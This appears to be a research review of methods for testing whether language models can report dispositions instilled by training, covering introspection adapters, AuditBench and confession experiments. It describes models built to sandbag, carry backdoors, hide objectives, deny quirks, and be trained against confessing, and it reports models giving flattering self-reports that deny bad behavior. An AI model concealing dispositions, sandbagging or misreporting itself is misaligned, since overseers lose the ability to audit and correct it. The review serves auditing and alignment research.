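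The researchers tested several ways this result could be misleading. The word "you" in the description might have led models to imagine themselves even when asked about AI agents in general. But when the researchers rewrote everything around the test items in the third person, it still made no difference whether the questions were about the model or about AI assistants (+0.37 and +0.38). The models might also have been withholding accurate answers. The researchers therefore gave them lists of behaviors and asked only how many they would do, so that a model never had to admit to a particular one. The answers still didn't predict behavior.

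The study found some sign of self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for other models' behavior, predictions based on the exact items still correlated with the model's own behavior at +0.12. This correlation came mainly from the bias and sycophancy tests, and it could also reflect a general skill at reading the items that the other models lacked. The three large models' plain self-reports were not clearly more accurate than the small models', though the study could have missed a modest improvement.

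The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, models working from a description gave rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher, so they weren't just choosing low numbers. Explaining the test more clearly could make models deny bad behavior more strongly. One model's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% once the model was told that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

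These results all concern native dispositions. They show how an apparently good report can come from something other than self-knowledge, but they don't show that models are unable to report instilled dispositions.

### A checklist for instilled dispositions

Most of Blandfort and Pawar's controls carry over to model organisms, and some become easier to run because the experimenters have the original model.

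| Check | How to run it | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable behavior | Measure each model repeatedly and estimate the noise ceiling | The report looks wrong because the measurement is noisy |
| Original model | Ask it the same questions with the same reporter | The tendency, or the claim, was there before training |
| AI agents in general | Ask both the trained and the original model about them | The report comes from general knowledge of chatbots |
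| Swapped models | Score each model's reports against the other models' dispositions | The answers would fit almost any model |
| Outside reader | Give another model the same information | The answer could be inferred from the prompt |
| Harmless counterpart | Install a similar disposition that doesn't sound bad | The model denies anything unflattering |
| Behavior with the reporter | Measure the behavior again with the reporter attached | The reporter changed the disposition |
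| Held-out test | Fix the questions, judge and settings before the final test | The experimenters picked whatever happened to work |

The question about AI agents in general is harder to interpret here than in the original study. Suppose the original model answers that neither it nor other assistants give in to users, while the trained model answers that both do. The trained model has then applied what it learned in training to AI assistants in general. This could easily happen with synthetic documents, which might change how a model represents assistants. If the original model also answered that both give in, that would instead point to ordinary guesswork.

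For the swapped models, the useful measure is how much higher the reports score, on average, against their own model's disposition than against the other models' dispositions. If "I agree too readily" appears in 30% of the deferential model's answers and 25% of the contrarian model's, the 30% is mostly a stock answer that doesn't depend on the model's disposition.

The harmless counterpart matters most when comparing training routes. Side effects of narrow fine-tuning are often harmful, while the quirks that researchers install with transcripts are often silly. If models deny the side effects and admit the quirks, the cause may be the harmfulness of the disposition rather than the training route.

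Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 expected results before scoring their held-out test data. Nine held, one held partly and three failed. In the development data, models had seemed to know themselves unusually well on two evaluations, with advantages of +0.21 and +0.17 over other models. On the test data, these became −0.11 and +0.03. Without a held-out test, researchers running a small study of model organisms could easily publish a finding like the one in the development data.

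### Whether another model could do as well

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of nine kinds of question about a model's own behavior. Some ask whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer, and others ask how often its code would use a certain feature. In one example, a short misleading statement added to a math problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10, although both models predicted that it would make no difference.

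The benchmark's main score subtracts what a model could get without looking at the particular example:

skill = raw score − score of a dummy predictor

If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 0.95 by always predicting "no change". Its skill is then 0, because the dummy predictor scores the same. The best of 18 models had an average skill of +0.147, where 1 is the maximum. A poor prediction can also get a respectable raw score. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that its code would use certain built-in functions 92% of the time, but the true rate was 20%. It still scored 0.48 under the rule 1 − (reported rate − measured rate)².

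Like correlation, skill gives a model no credit for correctly reporting that it almost always gives in to users, since the dummy predictor also uses the overall rate. Skill is more useful for testing whether a model can identify the exceptions.

Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models with reinforcement learning to answer such questions, and all three improved. To check whether the models were using special access to themselves, the researchers tested cross-model transfer, in which one model predicts another's behavior. A model with such access should predict itself better than another model could. They found no consistent advantage in self-prediction. A trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behavior better than the trained Llama model itself could. An advantage did appear on one task with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

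Qwen's success doesn't prove that Llama had no self-knowledge, because Qwen is the stronger model and might predict anything better. If s(A, B) is model A's score at predicting model B, experimenters can cancel out a constant difference in ability by testing all four combinations:

self-advantage = s(A, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B) − s(B, A)

Suppose Qwen scores 0.30 at predicting each model's behavior, while Llama scores 0.25 on its own and 0.15 on Qwen's. Qwen predicts both models better, but Llama does better on itself than its general ability would suggest, and the self-advantage is 0.10. Model organisms made from the same original model largely avoid this difference in general ability, since they start with the same abilities. The experimenters could give a contrarian model and a deferential one the same training in predicting behavior, then test whether each predicts its own behavior better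 than the other model does.

### Whether the report follows the behavior

A model might also repeat its training data without having acquired the disposition. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested for this with a checkpoint sweep, saving copies of their French-switching model at five points during training. They measured how well each copy had learned the behavior by subtracting the average French score of its answers without the trigger from the average with it. A difference of 0 means the model has learned nothing, and 1 means it switches to French exactly when it should. They then trained a separate reporter for each copy in the same way.

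The two early copies, saved after 10 and 100 training steps, had behavior scores of 0.00 and 0.26 and hit rates of at most 8%. By step 120 the behavior score had reached at least 0.70, and the hit rate was above 50% from then on. The final copy, at step 160, had a behavior score of 0.96, although its hit rate dipped slightly.

The copy from step 100 is the most informative. The dataset had 500 examples and the model saw eight per step, so it had seen all of them by step 63. This copy still didn't report the behavior well, which suggests that seeing the data isn't enough. However, the sweep covers only one behavior and has no copies with scores between 0.26 and 0.70. The method also builds each reporter from the model's internal response to its training data. That response may be too weak to use until the behavior has developed, so the result might not hold when the model is simply asked a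 question.

The same test would be useful on all four routes to deference. With transcripts, reports should appear at about the same time as the behavior if both come from the same internal change. With synthetic documents, reports that appeared well before the behavior would be strong evidence of recall.

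## Choosing and training the self-reporter

The same deferential model can seem unaware or well aware of its deference, depending on how the experimenters get the report. The simplest way is to ask the model directly. They can also train one adapter on many model organisms and attach it to the model under test, or train a new adapter for that model alone.

| Self-reporter | What it requires | Where a correct report might come from |
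|---|---|---|
| Plain question | A chat with the model | What the model learned, or a guess about chatbots |
| One adapter for many models | The model's weights, and many organisms built from the same original model | What the model learned, or a stock answer from the adapter's own training |
| One adapter per model | The model's weights and its fine-tuning data | What the model learned, or the fine-tuning data |

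Asking a plain question is the only way to measure how a training route alone affects self-reports, but the scores can be too low to compare. When Shenoy and colleagues put plain questions to model organisms built from three sizes of Qwen3, fewer than 10% of the answers were correct at each size. If all four deferential models scored that low, the experimenters would need either far more answers or a reporter that raises the scores to tell the routes apart.

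### One adapter for many organisms

Goel, Kim and colleagues built an early version of the shared adapter in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a small model, each to bring up its own topic, such as the NBA, when a prompt began with a secret code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of the copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. On a 5-point scale, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

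The adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger (4.66). It failed on an unfamiliar kind of fine-tuning, in which each copy learned from 100 news stories that expanded on one headline. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on these copies, barely above the 1.00 for a plain question. An adapter trained on the news copies scored 4.22 on news and only 1.22 on topics. Both kinds of copy had learned from supervised examples, so an adapter can almost completely fail to transfer even between copies that learned by the same route.

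Shenoy and colleagues kept the basic idea but used larger models, more varied organisms and an extra training stage. They built 682 organisms in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Category | Organisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only with a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
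| Obscured harmful behavior | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, and in most cases has harmless quirks as distractors |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Simple heuristics | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful role-play | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Harmless role-play | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |

For most categories, the researchers instructed a model to behave in the chosen way, kept the answers that a judge model said showed the behavior, and fine-tuned a copy on them. Every training example for a heuristic showed the heuristic, while only 6–15% of a rare-quirk organism's 10,000 examples showed the quirk. All eight categories rely on supervised examples, so the adapter never trains on a disposition learned from documents, from a reward or as a side effect of other training.

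The next step is to train the introspection adapter, A, on all the organisms jointly. It minimizes

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

where M is the original model, Δᵢ is the small adapter that turns it into organism i, x is a question about the model's behavior, and y is a correct description. One such description is "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". At each step, the researchers sample several organisms and questions, attach A to each organism, and adjust A to make the correct descriptions more probable. M and Δᵢ stay frozen. Since different organisms need different answers to the same question, A can't succeed by memorizing one answer per question. It has to make use of whatever Δᵢ has changed in the model.

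The wording of a question can still help the self-reporter a little. The researchers varied the training questions by category, and one question asks, "Which potentially harmful tendency is most characteristic of how you operate?" This suggests that the answer is a potentially harmful tendency, but not which one.

The last stage uses DPO to favor accurate descriptions over invented ones. The researchers hold 10% of the behaviors out of the earlier training and collect the adapter's descriptions of the organisms with those behaviors. A judge model scores each description from 1 to 10. The preferred description in a pair must score at least 7, and the other at least 2 points lower. The researchers also pair true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviors. This stage raised report rates on both familiar kinds of behavior and AuditBench.

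Every organism in this procedure comes with a behavior to describe, so the adapter never learns that "nothing unusual" can be the right answer. Some of the rare-quirk organisms never showed their quirk when tested, but the adapter was still trained on descriptions of it. For those organisms, it was learning to report the training data rather than a disposition. Leaving them out made no clear difference to the results, so they probably don't explain the adapter's success, but experimenters who want to study dispositions should leave them out anyway.

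### Effects of scale and diversity

Larger models gave much better reports when they had an adapter trained for reporting. On new behaviors of familiar kinds, the report rate rose from 37.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model tested (0.6 billion weights) to 77.3% for the largest (14 billion). Without the adapter, larger models did no better than smaller ones when asked plain questions.

More varied training also helped, but mostly on familiar kinds of behavior. For the 14-billion-weight model, the report rate on those rose from 20.5% with one training category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, whose models learned different behaviors and were then trained not to confess them, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then leveled off. The gap between the two tests grew from about 19 percentage points to more than 50. A developer who looked only at the first test would greatly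 overestimate how fast the adapter was becoming a general tool.

Adding more organisms of the same kinds barely improved the self-reporter. In Llama 3.3 70B, an adapter trained on 40% of the behaviors in each category did as well on AuditBench as one trained on all of them. Using 12 questions per organism instead of 100 also lowered a Qwen adapter's score by only about 6 points. Anyone building such a reporter would do better to spend the budget on more kinds of organism, preferably from more than one acquisition route.

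The mix of categories also affects which dispositions the adapter reports. When Shenoy and colleagues added harmless role-play to the training set, the report rate on AuditBench's misaligned models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the many harmless organisms made the adapter less likely to report harm. Only one of the eight possible sets of seven categories leaves out harmless role-play, so the 40.5% seems to come from a single adapter. If the effect is real, it complicates comparisons between routes, because an adapter trained mostly on harmless quirks might miss a harmful side effect for reasons unrelated to how the model acquired it.

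### The AuditBench result

The best-known result for introspection adapters is a 59% success rate on AuditBench. This is how often an AI investigator identifies a model's hidden behavior, not a report rate. The investigator chats with the model, uses whatever auditing tool it has, and makes ten guesses about the behavior. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded 53% of the time with the next-best tool and 44% of the time with the best tool that works on activations.

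In a later version of AuditBench, this lead shrinks to one point. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% there for scaffolded text completion, in which a second model writes openings and the model under test continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. A one-point difference between separate sets of runs is too small to show which tool is better.

In text completion, the model continues a text without being asked about itself, so its output isn't a self-report. On AuditBench, this method worked best on models trained on synthetic documents, where the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time, and helped much less with models trained on transcripts. A model that continues a text may simply reproduce the kind of document it learned from, so equal success on AuditBench doesn't imply equal self-knowledge.

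The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone, because some behaviors show up in ordinary conversation. It found the model that defers to users in only 17 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for a model that cares strongly about animal welfare. The adapter's own answers are more relevant to judging self-reports than the investigator's 59% success rate. The adapter was counted as correct on a model if even one of its answers contained a correct description, and it met that standard for 50 of the 56 models.

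Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on nine models that comply with harmful requests when the user writes them in a cipher. A second model used the adapter's answers to list five guesses about each model's behavior. On average, 57.8% of these lists included the loss of refusals, and none of the reports named the cipher. The adapter had never trained on anything resembling a cipher, so the result shows transfer to a new behavior, but not to a new training method, because these models also learned from supervised examples.

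### An adapter for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński avoid the need for transfer by training a separate adapter for each model, called SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report). They first look for a direction in the model's activations that represents the behavior. To do this, they run up to 500 prompts from its fine-tuning data and an equal number of ordinary prompts through the model, and record the activations h at the end of each prompt, just before the model answers. The behavior direction is the average difference:

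v = (1/N) Σ [h(fine-tuning promptᵢ) − h(ordinary promptᵢ)]

If the model is about to answer in French after the training prompts but not after the ordinary ones, v should contain something like "French". The researchers compute one such direction at each of eight layers. They then train the adapter on 37 general questions, each with the start of an answer already written, such as "One thing a user might find unusual is that". The questions never mention a particular behavior. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

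L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S

The first, L_CE, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the answers in normal English. The second keeps the behavior direction active while the model answers:

L_A = average over layers of max(0, η − cos(h, v))

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. With η set to 0.2, a cosine of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.15, and the penalty is 0 once the cosine reaches 0.2.

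Keeping "French" active could make the model answer in French instead of saying that it does so. The third term prevents this:

L_S = average over layers of max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

Here s is a direction that separates describing a behavior from performing it, and τ is a minimum value set for each layer. The researchers computed s from 168 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer mentioned a language, format or persona in plain English, and the other adopted it. They left French out of these pairs so that s could not reveal the answer for the French-switching model. Removing any one of the three terms caused the self-reports to collapse.

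Across eight test models, the average hit rate was 0.66 with SAR and 0.39 with an introspection adapter. SAR also produced about half as many hallucinations. The adapter's hit rate varied widely. It was 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases and on one that formats answers as a computer terminal, but 0.00 on the model that switches to French entirely. The adapter may have been trained on the two models with perfect scores, since the released training script includes them by default. Its average on the other six is about 0.19.

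The introspection adapter was also sensitive to how the researchers fine-tuned the organism. When they retrained the model that inserts French phrases using an adapter of rank 64 instead of 16 and stronger scaling, the hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. SAR stayed between 0.61 and 0.81. Other behaviors showed no consistent pattern, so larger adapters don't always make a behavior harder to detect. But if researchers comparing acquisition routes used different adapter settings for transcripts and reinforcement learning, they could easily mistake an effect of the settings for an effect of the route.

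### What access to the training data changes

SAR's successes are harder to interpret because it uses the fine-tuning data. An auditor who has the data can read it directly, and 30% of the French-switching model's examples have a French answer. SAR also activates a direction computed from the data before the model reports anything, so a correct report might only show that the model can name a concept that SAR activated.

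One check is to build a reporter for the original model, which never acquired the behavior, from the same data. If that model also reported switching to French, the report would have come from the data. The earliest copy in the checkpoint sweep is close to this control, and it almost never gave the right report. Another check would give the deferential model a direction from the contrarian model's data. If it then described itself as contrarian, its reports would come from the direction rather than its own behavior.

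SAR is also awkward for comparing the four routes to deference, because it reads activations at the end of a user's message and synthetic documents contain no such message. Reinforcement learning supplies prompts, but Kutsyk and Zieliński tested SAR only on models trained on supervised examples. The experimenters would have to change the method for at least one route, and that change could itself produce a difference in the scores. A shared adapter works the same way on every model, so it is the better choice for this comparison despite its more erratic results. SAR is more useful when someone has to audit one fine-tuned model and has its training data.

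### Training models to admit what they know

A model may know about a disposition and still deny it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained models to be more willing to admit such dispositions, without teaching them anything new about themselves. They wrote 385 school-level questions and turned each into two short conversations, one in which GPT-4.1 answers correctly and one in which it answers incorrectly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, which contain nothing about goals or secrets.

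They then gave the model tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. In one, it had to book travel for visitors but use only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked it to choose between two statements about whether it had hidden goals. They scored the answers by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of admissions that are true and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits. The trained model scored 0.98. The untrained model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. With follow-up questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the untrained one revealed none.

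The improvement depended on training the model to produce the false answers as well as to admit they were false. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task. They also used hard questions that the model reliably got wrong. Training it to call its wrong answers true, which matched what it believed, preserved much of the effect, while training it to call them false mostly didn't. The model seems to have learned to say what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct.

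This tests honesty and only weakly tests self-knowledge, because the hidden objective was written in the model's prompt. In a further experiment, the trained model answered questions about transcripts from the unmodified GPT-4.1, so it had not carried out the tasks itself. It did somewhat worse, but still much better than the untrained model. Disobedience may also have contributed, because the training lowered general compliance with system instructions from 72% to 61%, and the order to keep the objective secret was a system instruction. Li and colleagues think disobedience played a part but was not the main cause, and they warn that objectives trained into a model might give different results.

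Honesty training could still help experimenters compare routes. Suppose a model with a harmful side effect reports it less often than a transcript-trained model reports a silly quirk. The experimenters could give both models the same honesty training. If the gap closed, the first model had probably been denying something it could report.

### Could the adapter just create a confessing persona?

An introspection adapter might work by making the model play a character who confesses. Such a character would give many correct reports, but it would also give many convincing false ones when the model had nothing to confess. The persona is a problem only if it invents confessions, and some researchers train one on purpose. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives its "honest" reviewer a separate adapter and switches it off while the main model writes, so the reviewer cannot change the behavior it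 reviews.

There is good evidence that introspection adapters invent quirks, so using one could make reports worse than simply asking the model. When Kutsyk and Zieliński attached an adapter to their model trained only on ordinary human answers, the hit rate fell from 55% to 36%, and most of the wrong answers described quirks the model didn't have. On one version of the French-switching model, the adapter lowered the hit rate from 27% to 13%. On the two models where the adapter failed almost completely, at least 99% of the answers were confident but made up.

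Pushing a model toward honesty in other ways can have the same effect. One AuditBench tool adds an "honesty" direction, computed from honest and dishonest responses, to the model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered this way often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. The investigator succeeded 22.3% of the time with this tool, compared with 35.5% with chat alone.

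A very small adapter can produce much of the effect. In Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and that adding one fixed vector raised the report rate to 2.38 times its original level. They think this puts the model into an "introspection mode" that draws on knowledge it already has. Such a mode is hard to distinguish from a persona, but a vector that is the same for every organism can't contain hundreds of different dispositions, so the content of a correct report must come from the organism.

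A persona alone also can't explain how specific the correct reports are. A general willingness to confess would not lead one model to mention tidal pools and another to mention spelling errors. In a separate experiment, Shenoy and colleagues added yes-or-no questions about particular behaviors to the adapter's training, and its answers were then more than 90% accurate. A persona that confessed to everything would have said yes to behaviors the model lacked. The honesty training in *Spilling the Beans* also led to false admissions in only 0–1% of cases, though the model in that study could check its own prompt.

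In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) give better evidence against mere imitation. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and trained it to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The target explanations came from the original model and stayed fixed. A second loss term kept the model's ordinary answers close to the originals, but they still drifted slightly, which made some of the explanations outdated. In those cases, the model described its new behavior 79% of the time. A model that was only imitating its training examples should have repeated the old explanation.

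This happened only while the model's behavior stayed fairly close to the explanations. Without the second loss term, the behavior drifted further, and the model's explanations fitted its original behavior better than its current behavior. The self-reports in the study were also about single answers, not stable dispositions. The study therefore shows that training in self-reports can teach a model more than a script, but not that introspection adapters do so.

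Researchers could look inside the model to test whether an adapter's confession comes mostly from a persona. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices for fictional characters and estimated which internal components contributed to the choices and which to the self-reports. The two sets of contributions were more similar in models that reported their preferences accurately. If the deferential model's confession came mostly from a persona, the components behind it should overlap little with those that make the model give in to users.

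The evidence best fits a mixed explanation. The adapter makes the model willing to describe something unusual, and the organism's disposition determines what it describes if that disposition is strong or familiar enough. Otherwise, the model draws on confessions from the adapter's training. If reinforcement learning left the deferential model only slightly deferential, it would probably report some other quirk with confidence, and a low report rate alone would not show that this had happened.

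## Dispositions taught through synthetic documents

Most of the evidence on synthetic documents comes from AuditBench, which taught the same behaviors through documents and through transcripts. The document-trained models reported their behaviors far more often than the transcript-trained ones. This counts against the idea that self-reports get worse as training gets less direct, unless the models were just repeating the documents.

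### From a fictional setting to a disposition

For each behavior, Sheshadri and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.1 write a short fictional account in which a company called Nexus Research releases an assistant called PRISM-4, and researchers notice something odd about it. In the same prompt, they asked for about ten key facts, each describing one way the behavior shows up. Each fact had to describe the behavior explicitly, with as little scene-setting as possible. For the deferential assistant, one key fact might be that PRISM-4 accepted a pharmacist's wrong dosage in a hospital trial.

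A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then turned the setting and the facts into 40,000 documents per behavior. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, describe in more detail how to keep such documents varied. They wanted a model that adds the symbol § to its answer whenever it believes someone is testing it, so they invented a company whose "X100" models do this. They drew 11 key facts from the setting, and for each fact GPT-4.1 produced 75 types of document, 40 ideas per type and up to ten documents per idea. The maximum was therefore 330,000 documents, and the final set had 164,470, or about 90 million tokens.

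The next step is to fine-tune the model on the documents. This teaches a Llama model about PRISM-4 but gives it no particular basis for identifying itself as PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore test their models with a system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) that names the model PRISM-4 and doesn't mention the behavior.

A model's behavior can depend heavily on the name in its system prompt. Donnelly and colleagues' finished model added the § to 90.8% of its answers on MMLU, a well-known exam-style benchmark, without any system prompt, and to 99.7% when the prompt called it an X100. On multiple-choice questions from a safety benchmark, the rate rose from 0.5% to 18.9%. This model had also practiced using the symbol in a later training stage, so a model trained only on documents might depend even more on the name. Self-report tests should use the same system prompt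 when asking about the behavior as when measuring it. Otherwise, a model might show the disposition under one name and truthfully deny it under another.

Finally, the experimenters check that the behavior has appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues put each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring it out and had another model score the responses from 0 to 10. Every finished model had a larger share of responses scoring at least 5 than the original Llama 3.3 70B. But Szablewski and colleagues point out that AuditBench doesn't make the behavior equally strong across training methods. In their own experiments, they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until nearly every version of a model showed its quirk within 6 percentage points of a reference version. A few of the document-trained versions still fell slightly short.

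### How the two routes compare on AuditBench

AuditBench has 14 behaviors, such as deferring to users, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that only appears to solve impossible problems. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behavior separately through synthetic documents and through transcripts, then trained the models not to confess using one of two methods, for a total of 56 models. The transcript-trained models learned from 6,000 conversations per behavior, half from scenarios written to test for the behavior and half from ordinary chats.

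To train the models against confessing, the researchers had an automated questioner try to extract confessions from a model playing PRISM-4. Another model then rewrote the confessing answers so that they revealed nothing. The SFT version of this concealment training used the rewritten conversations as examples to copy. The KTO version also used the original confessions as examples to avoid.

The researchers measured the confession rate, their version of the report rate, on 50 prompts that the models hadn't seen in training and on prefills, which are answer openings that the model has to continue. The confession rates below come from Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of the benchmark, and the audit results from their later paper.

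| Measure | Transcript-trained | Document-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Confession rate before concealment training | about 9% | about 51% |
| Confession rate after KTO concealment training | about 1% | about 2% |
| Investigator's success using chat alone, after SFT concealment training | about 34% | about 40% |

The top row is the most useful for comparing the routes, because concealment training obscures the difference between them. Concealment training also includes 1,000 transcripts that show the behavior, so the finished document-trained models have seen demonstrations too. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which replicated part of the pipeline, explains that these transcripts help the model keep the behavior.

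The second row is less certain than the first. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that about 11% of their KTO training pairs had taught models to write the user's next message, and they retrained those models. The rates in the announcement seem to predate the retraining. The paper still reports that document-trained models confess more readily after concealment training.

These scores need to be compared with those of a model that has not learned the behaviors. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that the original Llama 3.3 70B falsely admits to four of the AuditBench behaviors in 17.5–20% of answers to questions about them. But those questions concern a particular behavior, whereas AuditBench's are general. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) provides a better baseline, which comes from asking general questions of a Llama model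 trained on the outputs of an ordinary assistant with no hidden behavior. That model's false confession rate was at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 behaviors. The two exceptions, at 16.5%, were promoting itself and seeking an emotional bond with the user, which a model might easily make up when pressed to name a goal.

So guessing can't explain the 51%, and it probably doesn't explain all of the 9%. The amount of training is a more serious problem for the comparison. Both kinds of model trained on their data once, in batches of eight, so the document-trained models had 5,000 updates and the transcript-trained ones had 750. All of the documents were about the behavior, but only half of the transcripts were. The model that wrote the transcripts also had instructions to deny the behavior if anyone asked, so some of the transcripts may have taught denial. A fairer test would give both kinds of model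 a similar number of tokens about the behavior, mixed with the same proportion of other data.

The two routes also differed in how often AuditBench's investigator could identify the behavior. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest configuration (documents with SFT concealment training) and 22.2% on the hardest (transcripts with KTO). The difference reflects both the route and the concealment training. When both routes used SFT concealment and the investigator could only chat with the model, the gap between routes was about six percentage points.

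Scaffolded text completion showed how much the document-trained models had retained from their training documents. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, and the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it and in 15 of 16 by using text completion.

### Trained reporters and the two routes

The available results suggest that an introspection adapter doesn't widen the gap, even though the document-trained models seem to have more to report. The adapter of Shenoy and colleagues failed completely on only six of the 56 models, so it must have given a correct answer for at least 22 of the 28 models on each route.

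*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) reports results for a similar adapter separately for each route. Its method creates extra training cases by averaging the weights of two model organisms. The blended model tends to show both behaviors, and the adapter learns to describe both. This makes it harder for the adapter to memorize its training models, which an ordinary adapter did within 300 steps.

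On AuditBench models with SFT concealment training, the method raised the report rate by 5.1 percentage points for transcripts (a 28% relative gain) and 3.7 points for documents (19%). These gains imply that the ordinary adapter started at about 18% on transcripts and 19% on documents. Documents with KTO concealment were the hardest combination. For transcripts with KTO, the method raised the rate by 7.3 points (a 44% relative gain), from an implied starting rate of about 17%.

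The large advantage of documents almost disappears in these figures. Concealment training may have removed it before the adapter was attached, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 9% and 51%. They would also fit the explanation that documents mainly supply the words for describing a disposition, since an adapter helps with that on both routes.

Documents with KTO are the hardest combination for the adapter, which is odd because transcripts with KTO are harder for chat-based audits. Prasanna and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They took activations from document-trained models that were about to answer a question about themselves, and used a tool to translate those activations into text. The text named the behavior 32–41% of the time after SFT concealment training, but only 5–6% after KTO. KTO may have damaged the models' access to the description instead of just training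 them to conceal it, which would leave an adapter with little to bring out.

### Are the models repeating what they read?

A model that has been trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's flattery, and is told that it is PRISM-4, could report the flattery by recalling what it learned from the documents. The report would be true if training had also produced the behavior, but it would be little help in determining whether models can report dispositions that nobody has described to them, which is what an auditor usually needs to know.

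AuditBench's instructions for writing the documents required the fictional setting to mention that PRISM-4 denies having the quirk. A model that acted out everything it had read would therefore deny it too. Instead, the document-trained models confessed about half the time, so they seem to have absorbed the description of the quirk better than the description of the denial. This fits the objection that they were reciting, since nearly every key fact states the quirk outright.

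Recall may also be part of how the disposition works. After training on documents alone, Donnelly and colleagues' model reasoned at length about whether it was in an evaluation and whether it should add the symbol, apparently remembering a rule and then applying it. If such a model reports the rule from memory, it correctly reports the cause of its behavior, so its reliance on recall is little reason to dismiss the report. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can't check in the same way whether the AuditBench models also do this.

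Prasanna and colleagues tested models that had never seen the documents. They took the 14 document-trained AuditBench models with SFT concealment training as teachers and recorded their answers to ordinary chat requests. For each teacher, they then trained a fresh copy of Llama 3.3 70B, the student, to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The students confessed much more often than their teachers. Depending on how strongly the system prompt encouraged disclosure, the average rate was 4%, 7% or 22% for the teachers and 16%, 40% or 65% for the students. The student figures are somewhat high because they use the best of many saved copies, but the researchers found that the result didn't depend on this selection.

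The students might have worked out the behavior from examples of it in the teachers' answers. To test this, the researchers removed every answer a grader had flagged as showing the behavior, and the confession rates didn't change significantly. One teacher had learned to become peppier as a conversation went on, a pattern that can't appear in a single answer. Its student still confessed to this in more than 80% of answers under the most direct prompt.

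These results rule out the crudest version of the objection, that a model can only report sentences from its own training data. But a model could still inherit its teacher's memory of the documents, because training a copy of the same model to imitate the teacher's probabilities can pull the copy's weights toward the teacher's in general. The text alone was evidently not enough, since when the researchers trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the same data, it confessed only 18% of the time under the most direct prompt.

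A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with transcript-trained teachers, whose training data contained no descriptions of their quirks. Prasanna and colleagues left them out because they rarely describe their quirks even before concealment training. If these teachers' students learned the behavior but couldn't report it, that would suggest that the other students had inherited the descriptions.

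### A control in which documents and behavior disagree

Experimenters could separate recall from self-knowledge by varying a model's documents and its behavior independently. This proposed experiment, which the AuditBench team did not run, needs four models, all called PRISM-4. Two would be trained on documents that describe PRISM-4 as deferential, and two on documents that describe it as contrarian. Experimenters would then use transcripts to train one model in each pair to be deferential and the other to be contrarian. *Tell, don't show* found that demonstrations influence behavior more than conflicting descriptions do, so the transcripts should usually determine how the models behave. Experimenters would still have to confirm this and keep training until models given the same kind of transcripts behaved alike.

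Let R(d, b) be the share of answers in which a model calls itself deferential. Here d is what the documents describe and b is how the model behaves, with + for deferential and − for contrarian. Then

document effect = ½ [R(+, +) + R(+, −) − R(−, +) − R(−, −)]

behavior effect = ½ [R(+, +) + R(−, +) − R(+, −) − R(−, −)]

Suppose a model with deferential documents and deferential behavior says it is deferential 80% of the time. The rate is 65% with deferential documents and contrarian behavior, 25% with contrarian documents and deferential behavior, and 10% when neither is deferential. The document effect is then 55 percentage points and the behavior effect 15. Such models would mostly be repeating what they had read, with their behavior having a smaller influence on their self-reports.

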